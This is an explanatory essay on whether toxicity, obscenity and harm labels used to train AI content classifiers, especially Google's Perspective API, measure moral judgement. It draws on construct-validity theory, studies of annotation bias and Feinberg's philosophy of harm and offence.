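# Toxicity and harm labels as measures of moral judgement in AI

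## What the labels are and what it would take for them to measure moral judgement

Developers of artificial intelligence train classifiers, programs that sort items into categories, to recognise objectionable text and conduct. The classifiers learn from examples that annotators, people paid or recruited to label items for a dataset, have marked as "toxic", "obscene", "harmful" or "unethical". Developers use the classifiers' scores to remove text from training data, to grade language models and, in some systems, to decide whether a model may go ahead with an action. Because words like "harmful" and "unethical" also belong to ordinary moral talk, people can easily read a high score as a moral verdict. Whether the score supports that reading depends on the question the annotators answered and on evidence that their answers track anything moral.

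### From a comment to a decision

Civil Comments, an archive of reader comments from news sites, is a typical source of labels. Crowd workers read each comment by itself, without the comment it replied to, and rated it "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" or "not toxic". Most comments have four raters. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) counts a comment as toxic when at least half of its raters chose one of the two toxic answers. By this rule, 7.6% of the paper's 1.25 million comments are toxic.

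Suppose four raters judge the reply "You obviously didn't read the article." Two answer "toxic", one "hard to say" and one "not toxic". Because half the raters called it toxic, aggregation (the step that turns several annotators' labels into one) records the comment as toxic, the same label it would get if all four had called it very toxic. A classifier is then trained on many comments labelled this way until its outputs are close to the labels, and it gives any new comment a score between 0 and 1. Suppose someone posts the same reply on another site and it scores 0.64. The site's operator treats scores above a chosen threshold as positive labels, so the comment is removed if the threshold is 0.5 but stays up if it is 0.7.

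*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) surveys 241 papers that use or study Perspective API, Google's toxicity scorer. It describes researchers applying ad hoc thresholds such as 0.7 to the scores, often without reporting the choice. The scores do not correspond to how common or severe the toxicity is, or to how many annotators would agree about it.

Annotators answer different questions in different datasets, and the resulting labels fall into three groups. Annotators give a text a toxicity label if they find it rude, disrespectful or likely to drive people out of a discussion. Annotators or models give a text a harm label if they judge that it falls in a category that a safety policy forbids or restricts. An ethics label is an annotator's answer to a direct question about whether a described act is wrong, bad or acceptable. Only ethics labels come from a question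 asked in moral terms, which makes them more plausible measures of moral judgement but doesn't show that they measure it.

### Three possible targets

A moral judgement is a person's verdict that an act, person or practice is morally wrong, permissible or required. Someone who interprets a toxicity or harm label morally could mean that it measures the moral judgements of some population. They could also mean that it measures whether an act is actually wrong, which a whole population can be mistaken about, or whether the act complies with a rule, such as a platform's content policy or a statute.

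An act can break a rule and be widely condemned without being wrong. The US Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 punished anyone who hid a person escaping from slavery. A Kentucky farmer who hid a runaway in his barn broke that law, and most of his white neighbours would probably have condemned him, but he did nothing wrong. Perfectly accurate labels for rule-breaking and for his neighbours' judgements would both be positive for his act, while a perfectly accurate label for wrongness would be negative.

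The evidence needed to check a label also depends on what the label is supposed to measure. To check it against people's moral judgements, a researcher has to specify which people and then ask them. To check it against a rule, the researcher reads the rule and defers to whoever has the authority to interpret it. There is no agreed set of correct answers for checking it against wrongness itself, because philosophers disagree about what makes acts wrong, and some deny that there is any fact to measure.

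### Construct validity

Psychologists have worked for seventy years on how to measure things that nobody can observe directly. In their terms, a construct is the defined property that a measurement should capture, and construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of that property.

The idea of construct validity came from a committee of the American Psychological Association, which worked from 1950 to 1954 on what researchers should establish about a psychological test before publishing it. Its classic statement is Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). One established way to validate a test was to correlate its scores with a criterion, such as job performance. An employer may not care whether applicants can manipulate blocks, but will care whether scores on a block test predict how well they do the job.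 This works as long as everyone accepts the criterion. Cronbach and Meehl say construct validity becomes the issue when no available criterion seems entirely adequate. That is clearly the case for moral wrongness.

Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to justify using the test to predict sweating, but not to show that the test measures proneness to anxiety, because it might measure academic ambition instead. The scores also correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aim, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. Together, these results support the anxiety interpretation because they fit a theory of anxiety. Cronbach and Meehl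 call such a theory a nomological network, meaning the set of laws that relate a construct to other constructs and to things people can observe.

Evidence based on a network convinces only people who accept that network. If researcher A uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and researcher B includes repressed hostility, evidence that persuades B that a test measures aggressiveness will persuade A that it does not. Similarly, someone who thinks that only consequences make acts wrong will not accept the same validation study for a measure of wrongness as someone who thinks that lying is wrong whatever its consequences, at least for the acts on which their theories differ.

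The same paper describes a more hopeful precedent, the thermometer. People first checked thermometers against their own sense of hot and cold, which is a poor instrument. They came to trust the thermometer over that sense because observers agreed on the readings, samples of one material melted at nearly the same reading, and a physical theory eventually explained why mercury expands with heat. A defender of ethics labels could hope for similar progress, from fallible annotators to an instrument better than any of them. That hope isn't absurd, but thermometers could be checked against melting points, and it is hard to name an equivalent for wrongness that people with rival moral theories would accept.

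Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice on validating measures, so the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, applied the argument to computer science, where they saw researchers treating proxies as if they were the constructs themselves. For example, COMPAS, which scores defendants' risk of reoffending in the American justice system, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, so it counts false arrests and misses crimes that lead to no arrest.

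In *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) applied the same thinking to systems that generate text. They separate four things: the broad concept, which covers everything people mean by a word; an explicit definition of what to measure; the instruments (guidelines, classifiers, aggregation rules); and the resulting measurements. They argue that machine-learning researchers tend to go straight from the broad concept to the instruments. Without an explicit definition, annotators have to rely on their own understandings of the word, which may conflict.

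### What counts as evidence

Jacobs and Wallach list seven kinds of evidence. One is whether the scores look plausible, and another is whether they support known hypotheses about the construct. The other five are more directly relevant to moral labels.

An instrument has content validity if it covers everything that belongs to the construct and nothing else. Wallach and colleagues give the example of text that demeans social groups. A first definition might list comparisons of people to animals, objects or diseases, and members of those groups might then point out that it omits slurs, or calling disabled people "inspirational". A toxicity label omits much more when used as a measure of wrongdoing in general, since it can miss a fraud committed through a polite letter.

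Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same construct, provided that those measures have passed scrutiny. Scores from COMPAS would probably correlate well with those of any other program that uses arrests in place of crimes, even if arrests are a poor measure of crime. Hartmann and colleagues describe the same problem with toxicity benchmarks, whose labels usually come from the annotation scheme behind Perspective's own training data. A good result shows agreement with that scheme, but not whether the scheme captures toxicity.

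Discriminant validity is the reverse requirement, that scores should not vary with things unrelated to the construct. Yue and Vance found a failure of this kind when they had language models do the annotators' job. Among comments that human raters had called non-toxic, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku flagged as toxic 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those that used it four or more times. The figures for a single human rater were 6% and 10%. Haiku labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but changed its answer when "they" replaced "you".

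Predictive validity is the extent to which scores predict something outside the measure that should be related to the construct. It differs from a classifier's accuracy on labels held back from training, because those labels are part of the measure. If a score measures people's moral judgements, it should help predict whom they blame or when they think someone owes an apology.

Finally, the psychologist Samuel Messick argued in the 1980s that the consequences of using a measure are part of its validity. A filter that suppresses demeaning text may also suppress what a system writes when members of the demeaned group ask for help describing their own lives. Wallach and colleagues add that validity in one context doesn't carry over to the next, and that high-stakes uses require stronger evidence. A score good enough to sort comments for a human moderator may not be nearly good enough for software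 that acts on it alone.

### Why agreement is not enough

Dataset builders seldom report evidence of these kinds. They usually report agreement, a statistic that summarises how often annotators give the same item the same label. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten people from annotation teams. They conclude that agreement is one useful indicator of reliability, meaning whether a measurement repeats, but that it is a mistake to treat it as evidence of validity, because annotators can share a misreading.

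Jacobs and Wallach write each measurement of a person's height as the true height plus an error. The mean of many measurements converges on the true height if the errors average out to zero. But if every ruler reads one centimetre too long, the mean converges on the true height plus one centimetre, and taking more measurements doesn't correct it. Similarly, if annotators all mistake bluntness for wrongdoing, collecting more of their labels won't remove the error. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on language models as judges, treats random error as a problem of reliability and systematic error as a problem of validity. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026) gives a classroom example in which annotators can agree closely about which pupils are engaged, but software trained on their labels will still miss engaged pupils who are quiet.

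Agreement can also rise for reasons that have little to do with what the labels are meant to measure. *Annotator in the Loop* (Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues, 2024) reports two pilot studies on qualities of online comments such as respect and moral outrage. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.25 in the first pilot and from 0.12 to 0.43 after the team refined its definitions. Clearer instructions probably made people answer more alike. That is useful, but it doesn't show that people identified moral outrage more accurately with the new definitions.

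A classifier's agreement with human labels has the same limit. Yue and Vance asked whether toxicity rises as replies go deeper into a thread. It falls by 0.12 percentage points per level according to the human labels, but rises by 0.93 according to Haiku's. They proved that a labeller could match the human labels almost perfectly (0.9 on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance), flag the same number of comments, and still produce any trend between a fall of 1.30 points and a rise of 1.65.

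How strongly agreement among annotators supports the labels depends partly on what the labels are meant to measure. If they are meant to measure what a given population judges to be wrong, and a representative sample of that population answers exactly that question, wide agreement in the sample is close to direct evidence. Agreement is much weaker evidence if the annotators come from a different population or answered a question about rudeness, and it cannot by itself show that the population is right.

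Better statistics help with part of the problem. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus*, built their labels as a measurement from the start. They first set out seven levels of speech, from supportive to genocidal, then had 11,143 annotators answer ten questions about comments from a pool of 50,070. Their model takes the odds that an annotator picks one answer over the next lower one and sets

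log-odds = θ − δ − α − τ,

where θ is the hatefulness of the comment, δ the difficulty of the question, α the annotator's reluctance to call things hateful, and τ the rarity of that answer. Estimating α separately stops a comment from scoring high merely because it drew touchy annotators. A tendency that all the annotators share stays in θ, since the model has nothing to compare it with.

Reliability still matters, because labels that change at random can't measure anything. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) points out that a tool that fails to measure one bias may still work well for another. Similarly, a toxicity label could measure wrongness poorly but rudeness fairly well.

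### A thousand acts

An invented example shows how this affects a classifier. Of 1,000 acts, 100 are wrong, and annotators give a positive label to 60 of the wrong acts and 90 of the other 900.

| | Wrong | Not wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label positive | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Label negative | 40 | 810 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Suppose a classifier predicts the label perfectly, so its developers can report 100% accuracy. It still catches only 60 of the 100 wrong acts, and only 60 of the 150 acts it flags, or 40%, are wrong. It matches the moral facts on 870 of the 1,000 acts, while a program that never flagged anything would match them on 900.

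The label helps in choosing which acts to examine first, because a flagged act is four times as likely to be wrong as an act drawn at random (40% against 10%). If the 130 mismatches were random errors, a classifier trained on many more acts could learn the pattern behind the labels and become more accurate than the labels. Mismatches that follow a pattern of their own do the damage, because the classifier learns that pattern too.

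The arithmetic is the same whether "wrong" means wrong in fact, judged wrong by some population or against a rule. A researcher can collect the table's missing column for a rule or a population's judgements, but to fill it in for wrongness in fact, they would need moral conclusions that don't come from the labels.

Something similar has already happened in American health care, as Jacobs and Wallach describe. Some programs offer extra help to patients with complex conditions, and they choose patients using software that predicts future costs as a stand-in for needs. Obermeyer and colleagues found that only 18% of the patients selected by one such model were Black. Black and white patients with similar needs had very different costs because they had different access to care, so predicting costs more accurately would not have closed the gap.

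## Toxicity and obscenity

Perspective API, a free service that Google's Jigsaw unit launched in 2017, has been the standard source of toxicity scores for most of the past decade. A website or researcher sends it text and gets back a number between 0 and 1. At its peak it processed 500 million requests a day, according to Hartmann and colleagues. Publishers including the *New York Times* built it into their comment systems.

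Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity, Perspective's main score, as any "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment that is likely to make someone leave a discussion". Perspective scores several other attributes separately, and Votta's *peRspective* (2019), a software package for querying the service, lists Jigsaw's one-line definitions of them. An insult is an insulting, inflammatory or negative comment about a person or group. A threat describes an intention to inflict pain, injury or violence. An identity attack is a negative or hateful comment that targets someone because of their identity. Profanity is swear words and other obscene language.

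These definitions are loose. "The minister broke her promise" is a negative comment about a person, so it seems to count as an insult. Hartmann and colleagues add that Jigsaw never explained how the attributes relate to toxicity, or whether together they cover all of it.

### From personal attacks to toxicity

*The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) traces the project to a meeting between Jigsaw's team and women targeted by Gamergate, a harassment campaign in the video-game world. The team concluded that abuse was silencing people and driving them out of conversations.

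In an early study, *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) asked crowd workers whether comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages contained a personal attack or harassment, a narrower question than whether they were toxic. They tried several wordings and kept the one that produced the most agreement on 1,000 comments. At least ten annotators then labelled each of 115,737 comments. Attacks made up 0.9% of the comments drawn at random and 16.9% of those that users had written around the time Wikipedia blocked them for attacking others. Agreement was 0.45 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like Cohen's kappa, corrects for chance.

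Wikipedia forbids personal attacks, so it was fairly clear what these labels should mark, and an editor who doubted a label could check the policy. Jigsaw then asked crowd workers to rate comments for toxicity, a broader category, on a four-point scale. The workers also marked separately whether each comment was profane or obscene, sexually explicit, insulting, threatening or an attack on someone's identity. They judged toxicity using a one-sentence definition and eight examples instead of a site's policy.

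Jigsaw released much of its data through three competitions on Kaggle, a Google site for machine-learning contests. The first used about 160,000 Wikipedia comments that 5,000 crowd workers had rated, according to Jigsaw's *Research* page. The catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, lists six labels for these comments: obscene, toxicity, severe toxicity, threat, insult and identity attack. The second competition used about two million comments from Civil Comments, and the third asked entrants to use both collections to build a model for several languages. Some 4,500 teams entered the first competition, so Jigsaw's idea of toxicity soon shaped many classifiers built outside Jigsaw.

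### "And" in the definition, "or" in the instructions

Under the published definition, a toxic comment must be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and must also be likely to make someone leave. Under the instructions to annotators, which Rieder and Skop quote, a comment was toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". "Otherwise" may imply that rudeness is one way of driving people out, but an annotator following the instructions did not need to check whether a rude comment would do so.

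Four invented comments show the difference.

| Comment | Rude? | Likely to make someone leave? | Toxic by the published definition? | Toxic by the instructions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Get lost, you moron, nobody wants you here." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Happy birthday, you useless old goat!" | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| "Remember that your employer can read everything you post here." | No | Yes | No | Yes |
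| "I read the report differently." | No | No | No | No |

The instructions therefore produce a wider label than the definition describes, and a positive label doesn't show which condition the comment met. Rudeness probably accounts for most positive labels, since an annotator can see rudeness in the text but has to guess what a stranger will do after reading it. A site operator who relies on the published definition will think a high score predicts that people will leave the discussion, but the classifier learned from labels that annotators could give for rudeness alone.

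Jigsaw's published definition of severe toxicity still has the "or", so a comment can qualify just by being very likely to make people leave a discussion. Taken literally, the two definitions would make a courteous comment of that kind severely toxic but not toxic.

Researchers also dispute whether toxic comments drive people away. In a Wikimedia Foundation survey that Wulczyn and colleagues cite, 54% of people who had experienced online harassment said they took part less in the project where it happened. Hartmann and colleagues cite contrary evidence. In a field experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, people whose social media feeds had toxic content removed spent less time on them. Saveski and colleagues found that toxic conversations on Twitter tended to have more replies and deeper threads than other conversations.

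These findings could all be true, because the survey asked people who had been targets, while the experiment and the Twitter study covered everyone who was reading or replying. A cruel joke can drive out the person it mocks while holding everyone else's attention. If so, whether a comment is likely to make someone leave depends on who is reading it, and a classifier that receives only the text cannot account for the reader.

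### What a score of 0.9 means

According to Jigsaw's documentation, which Rieder and Skop quote, a score indicates how likely a reader is to perceive the comment as having the attribute. A remark that nearly everyone finds slightly rude could therefore correctly score higher than a vicious one whose meaning many readers miss.

The meaning of "likely" here depends on how the developers trained the classifier. Wulczyn and colleagues compared two methods. If seven of ten annotators call a comment an attack, the first method uses the majority view, "attack", as the training label, and the classifier's score estimates the probability that a majority would call a comment an attack. The second method uses 0.7 as the label, and the score estimates the share of annotators who would call a comment an attack. Training on shares worked better, even for predicting the majority view. Civil Comments also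 stores its labels as shares, but *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) converts them to yes-or-no labels, as do Yue and Vance.

Perspective's scores don't reliably have either meaning. Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw normalised them against a dataset in which half the comments were toxic, and hardly any real discussion looks like that. Suppose that a score *s* is exactly right on such a balanced dataset. On a site where a share π of the comments is toxic, Bayes' rule then gives

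odds that the comment is toxic = s/(1 − s) × π/(1 − π).

On Civil Comments, where 7.6% of comments count as toxic, a score of 0.9 gives odds of 9 × 0.082, or about 0.74, which is a 43% probability that a comment is toxic. On a site where 1% of comments are toxic, the same score gives a probability of about 8%. Even this correction assumes that both the toxic and the harmless comments on the site resemble those in the balanced dataset.

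Perspective also receives no information about who is speaking, to whom or in reply to what, so a sentence gets the same score whether it is an insult to a stranger or a joke between friends. Hartmann and colleagues report that the system scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its documentation. A long post that turned abusive only in its last paragraph could therefore score as harmless.

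### "I am a gay man"

Soon after the launch, researchers and activists noticed that harmless sentences scored as toxic if they named certain groups. In 2018, Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw published an evaluation of the problem, in which sentences such as "I am a gay man" scored as toxic only because they named an identity. Another example, from a Jigsaw presentation, was an announcement that the Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today, which scored 0.82.

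Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* reports that when Jigsaw's team audited the training data again, they found toxic labels on most comments containing terms for race, religion and gender. People who attack gay users tend to use the word "gay", so the word predicted the label. The classifier learned the association and applied it to people describing themselves, which can happen even if the annotators made no mistakes.

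Jigsaw responded in two stages. First, Dixon and colleagues listed 51 identity terms and put them into toxic and harmless template sentences to see how each term changed the score. They then added text from Wikipedia articles containing those terms, which they treated as non-toxic, until the toxic share of the texts containing each term was close to that of the whole dataset. Second, *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) released the Civil Comments data, with 450,000 comments labelled for the identities they mention, and proposed better tests. One test measures how often a random toxic comment that doesn't mention a group scores higher than a random harmless comment that does. If this figure is low, no single threshold can treat the group fairly.

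Few companies would have published such a failure and then run a public competition on it, but the repair had limits. Rieder and Skop note that the list of terms covered ethnicity, sexual orientation, age and disability but not social class. Borkan and colleagues acknowledge that their tests assume reliable labels, so the tests can show that a classifier departs from the annotators' verdicts on comments about gay people, but not that those verdicts are unfair. Later studies found that the service overestimated the toxicity of LGBTQ content and African-American English. *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2023) showed that the service also scored German text too high compared with its English translation.

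### What researchers did with the scores

Of the 241 papers that Hartmann and colleagues reviewed, 83 tested Perspective as a classifier and 18 criticised it. The other 140 used it as a tool: 50 to study online discussion, 29 to filter language models' training data and 61 to evaluate language models. Some of these 140 papers aimed to measure toxicity in Jigsaw's sense. Others used the score to measure hate speech, political incivility or the safety of language models without mentioning that it was designed for something else.

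Gervais and colleagues (2025) tested one of these substitutions by comparing Perspective's scores for tweets by members of the US Congress with human coders' judgements of whether the tweets were uncivil. They measured agreement with F1, which combines the share of flagged tweets that are uncivil with the share of uncivil tweets that are flagged, and equals 1 when both are perfect. The best F1 at any threshold was 0.33, which a classifier could get by catching a third of the uncivil tweets and being wrong about two thirds of the tweets it flagged. Political scientists don't define incivility exactly as Jigsaw defines toxicity, so this counts mainly against using toxicity scores to measure incivility. It is still a poor result for Perspective, because Jigsaw's definition of toxicity begins with rudeness.

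The scores also changed over time. Jigsaw retrained its model with good reason, since slurs and coded insults keep changing, but users could not stay on an old version. Pozzobon and colleagues (2023) rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that researchers use to test whether language models produce toxic continuations. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, a net fall of 49% in the number counted as toxic. A new language model graded on the later scores could therefore look safer than an old one graded on the earlier scores, even if the two wrote identical text. Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the toxicity test in HELM, a widely used set of benchmarks, and the ranking of its 37 models changed.

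Hartmann and colleagues argue that such errors compound when developers use Perspective both to filter training data and to grade the resulting models. If Perspective wrongly flags harmless writing by gay people, a developer who uses it to clean a training corpus deletes that writing, and the resulting model is worse at understanding gay people and writing as they do. The model still does well when the developer grades it with Perspective, because the score doesn't detect missing harmless text. Other researchers trained classifiers on Perspective's scores and then tested them against Perspective's scores, so any error the two shared counted as a success. Hartmann and colleagues base their argument on how published projects used the tool, and they acknowledge that they haven't measured the size of the effect.

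### Managing a discussion

Jigsaw built the toxicity label for a more modest purpose, and the case for using it that way is much stronger. Conversation AI, the research effort behind Perspective, advises against automated moderation on its website because the models make too many errors. It suggests using the scores to help moderators choose what to review, readers choose what to read, and authors reconsider what they are about to post. The Spanish newspaper *El País* has used Perspective to warn commenters before they post.

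An imperfect score can still rank comments very well. The best personal-attack classifier that Wulczyn and colleagues built scored a random attack higher than a random harmless comment about 97% of the time, and it predicted annotators' views about as well as the pooled answers of three crowd workers. A moderator who starts with the highest scores will reach most of the abuse early. She can also read the thread and leave up a comment that turns out to be a joke or a quotation.

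Moderators also don't need a moral reason to remove something. A librarian who asks two people to stop chatting wants the reading room to be quiet and is not accusing them of wrongdoing. Some of Perspective's experimental attributes, including "incoherent", "unsubstantial" and "likely to reject", are openly non-moral. Jigsaw trained them on comments that moderators at the *New York Times* had sorted. A moderator can reasonably reject a trivial comment without judging its author immoral. If toxicity is likewise a standard that a host adopts for the good of the conversation, the label can serve its purpose without measuring moral judgement.

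### What is moral in the definition

Some of the definition's terms do have a moral side. "Disrespectful" is the most clearly moral, since many moral theories hold that people owe one another respect. But respect in that sense means treating people as having rights and interests that count, which is compatible with telling them bluntly that they have behaved badly. An annotator reading a single comment is more likely to judge its tone. "Rude" describes bad manners, and standards of manners differ between groups and can sometimes be ignored for good reason. "Unreasonable" can describe unfairness, but also bad logic. The condition about leaving is a prediction, and the moral importance of someone leaving depends on who leaves and why. Harassing a woman until she leaves a forum wrongs her, but a swindler who leaves because other members have exposed him has not been wronged.

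Suppose a tenant writes to her landlord on a neighbourhood forum: "You knew about the mould and let my kids breathe it for two years. You're a disgrace." Annotators could well find this disrespectful, and the landlord could well stop posting, so it may be toxic by both the definition and the instructions. Whether the tenant did anything wrong depends on whether the accusation is true and whether she had fairer ways to make it, but the annotators weren't asked about either. Rieder and Skop similarly object that the word "toxicity" doesn't distinguish between trolling, an intention to harm and justified outrage. They add that norms of civility can protect people with little power, but can also oblige them to stay polite about their own mistreatment.

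The name "toxicity" probably encourages people to mistake the label for a verdict on the author. Fewer people would do so if it were called "likely to strike readers as rude." Tech Policy Press' *Examining the use of the words health and toxicity in content moderation* reports on researchers who argue that "toxic" makes an ambiguous label sound like a scientific quantity, although people interpret it through their own values.

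Toxicity labels and moral judgements surely overlap, because much of what annotators call toxic is gratuitous cruelty to strangers. But the overlap comes from what people happen to post in comment sections, not from the question annotators answered.

### Obscenity

An obscenity label is simpler and records whether a text contains taboo words. Jigsaw defines profanity as swear words, curse words and other obscene or profane language, and its experimental "obscene" attribute as obscene or vulgar language such as cursing. Both definitions are circular, but this causes few problems in practice because fluent speakers mostly know which words are taboo.

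People avoid a taboo word because of the word itself, whatever it refers to. "Faeces" and "shit" name the same thing, but a doctor can use only the first in a letter to a patient. A simple list of words would therefore catch much of what an obscenity classifier is meant to detect. American law uses "obscene" differently, for sexual material that fails a test the Supreme Court set out in *Miller v. California* (1973). A text can fail that test without containing any swear words. Jigsaw has a separate attribute, "sexually explicit", for references to sexual acts and body parts.

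Swearing and hostility often occur together, which makes them easy to confuse. The examples that Votta scored with Perspective in 2021 include the question "What the hell is going on?" and the comment "Annoying and irrelevant! I'd rather watch the paint drying on the wall!" The question attacks nobody, but its toxicity score was 0.61, compared with 0.35 for the comment, which belittles someone's work. The comment scored higher for insult, at 0.44 compared with 0.32. Two sentences prove little, but they fit a pattern that developers acknowledge. Jigsaw describes severe toxicity as less sensitive to comments that include "positive uses of curse words", which implies that the ordinary toxicity score is more sensitive to them. The developers of Detoxify, an open-source classifier trained on data from the three Jigsaw competitions, warn that it tends to score profanity as toxic "regardless of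 the tone or the intent of the author". Comments that quote a slur to condemn it can also receive high toxicity scores.

Some people believe that swearing is wrong in itself, often for religious reasons, and for them an obscenity label would identify one kind of wrong act. Many more object to it only in certain company, such as in front of small children or at a funeral, but the text alone seldom shows who is present. Otherwise, the label has very little to do with morality. A man who swears with joy when his daughter's scan comes back clear wrongs nobody, and the label would miss a blackmail threat written without swear words.

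### After 31 December 2026

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* states that Perspective will remain active until 31 December 2026. Jigsaw stopped considering access requests in February. It says that AI has advanced and that demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen. It offers no migration help and names no successor, though it mentions that Perspective has inspired other tools.

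Detoxify is the most used open alternative, and anyone can keep a copy of it, so no company can withdraw it. But it was trained on Jigsaw's labels, so it inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity, and it covers seven languages to Perspective's eighteen. OpenAI offers a free moderation service with thirteen fixed categories, but the company can change the underlying model at any time, as Google can with Perspective. Google still sells text moderation through Google Cloud's *Moderate text*, which defines toxic content as "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and doesn't mention people leaving a discussion. A customer who switches from Perspective therefore gets a "toxic" label that covers only rudeness. Guard models check text against a written safety policy, so whoever writes the policy chooses the definition.

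Hartmann and colleagues conclude that no available classifier has both a fixed version that users can cite and a clear definition of what it measures. Between May and August 2026 they ran 77 public datasets through Perspective and published scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, so that developers of new classifiers can compare their results with Perspective's. They have also asked Jigsaw to release the models for each language and its annotation guidelines. Researchers will still be able to look up the published scores after Perspective closes, but unless Jigsaw releases this material, they won't be able to score a new sentence or find out why an old one scored as it did.

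## Offence, harm and moral wrongness

Users of whatever replaces Perspective will have to decide what they can infer from a positive label about the person who wrote the text. The label could mean that the text offends people, that it harms someone, or that writing it was wrong. Legal philosophers have taken care to distinguish these, because a state that punished whatever its citizens found offensive would leave them little freedom.

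### Mill and Feinberg

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may force an adult to act or refrain only to prevent harm to others. Neither the adult's own good nor his neighbours' disapproval is a sufficient reason. How much freedom this "harm principle" protects depends on what counts as harm. Holtug (2002) points out in *The harm principle* that if any bad effect on a person counts, the principle doesn't protect liberty well enough. For example, a woman who wins a promotion may make her rival miserable, but hardly anyone thinks the state should stop her from taking it.

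The most influential answer comes from the American philosopher Joel Feinberg's *Harm to Others* (1984). Feinberg distinguishes setting back a person's interests, meaning the things she has a stake in, such as her health, income or reputation, from wronging her, which means violating her rights without justification or excuse. He argues that the harm principle should cover only conduct that does both.

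A baker who opens a better shop across the street sets back the older baker's financial interests but wrongs nobody. A man who takes his neighbour's car without asking wrongs her, even if he returns it washed and refuelled and she ends up better off. An arsonist both sets back the householder's interests and wrongs him. Feinberg notes elsewhere that an earthquake can cause enormous harm in the ordinary sense, but not in the usual legal sense, which requires a person to have invaded the victim's interests.

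In *Offense to Others* (1985), Feinberg uses "offence" to cover unpleasant states of mind such as disgust, shame, embarrassment and annoyance. In the strict sense, a person takes offence only if she blames the feeling on someone's wrongful conduct and resents him for it. Feinberg treats offence as less serious than harm because most such feelings pass without setting back any interest. He judges how serious an offence is by how strong and lasting the reaction is, how many people would share it, how easily they could have avoided the experience and whether they knowingly risked it. He weighs this against how much the conduct matters to the person doing it, its value to society, whether that person could have done it elsewhere and whether they acted out of spite.

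A toxicity score could at best estimate how many readers would react badly to a comment. The comment's text doesn't show whether readers could easily have looked away, or how much the author needed to say it.

Consent also affects whether conduct wrongs someone. *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* describes Feinberg's liberalism as the view that only wrongful harm and wrongful offence to others are good reasons for making conduct a crime. In that description, the view is qualified by an old legal maxim that a person who consents suffers no wrong.

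Moral wrongness is broader than anything on this list, because an act can be wrong without being a proper matter for the law. For example, someone who breaks a secret promise to a dying friend may act wrongly even if no living person is worse off. Feinberg observes in *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle* that legal enforcement of morality would pose no dilemma if all immoral conduct were socially harmful. The dilemma arises because some immoral conduct may not be.

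It is difficult to measure wrongness by measuring harm. If "harm" means any setback to interests, the measure will count surgery and fair competition as wrong. If it means a wrongful setback, annotators have to decide what is wrongful before they can apply the label, so the label can't be used to determine wrongness. Tahzib, in *What Is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle*, discusses a similar objection by the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that judgements about harm depend on earlier judgements about people's rights and duties.

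### Six cases

Offence, harm and moral wrongness need not occur together, as six cases show. A man tells the friend who helped him move house, "You're a fucking legend." A landlord who won't let to Black tenants writes to a Black applicant, "Thank you for coming to see the flat. I'm afraid it has gone to someone else, and I wish you luck with your search." A blackmailer writes, "I would hate your wife to see these photographs. Could you kindly send £5,000 by Friday?" A woman reports that a stranger called her colleague a racial slur. She repeats the word and says that nobody should put up with such abuse. A surgeon cuts open a patient who has agreed to the operation. After a car kills their dog, a family cooks and eats it at home with the curtains closed.

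In the table, "harmful" means only that the act sets back someone's interests, which leaves the question of wrongness to its own column.

| Case | Offensive? | Harmful? | Wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affectionate swearing | Not to the friend | No | No |
| Courteous refusal because of race | Not while the reason stays hidden | Yes | Yes |
| Polite blackmail | Frightening more than offensive | Yes | Yes |
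| Slur quoted to condemn it | To some people | Usually not | Usually not |
| Surgeon's incision | No | For a while, in exchange for a larger benefit | No |
| Family eats its dead dog | To many who hear of it | Not obviously | Disputed |

Offence is a poor guide to wrongness in these examples. The landlord and the blackmailer do the clearest wrongs, but both write politely. A classifier that has learned to associate swearing with toxicity may well rate the compliment as more toxic than either letter because the compliment contains swearing.

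The landlord's letter is the hardest case for any system that reads only text. Another landlord who sent the same words because an earlier applicant had already signed the lease would do nothing wrong. The first landlord's reason makes his act wrong, but the letter doesn't state that reason, so even a perfect reader of English could not find it. The surgeon raises the reverse problem, because "He cut her open while she lay unconscious" is true of him but could also be true of a murderer.

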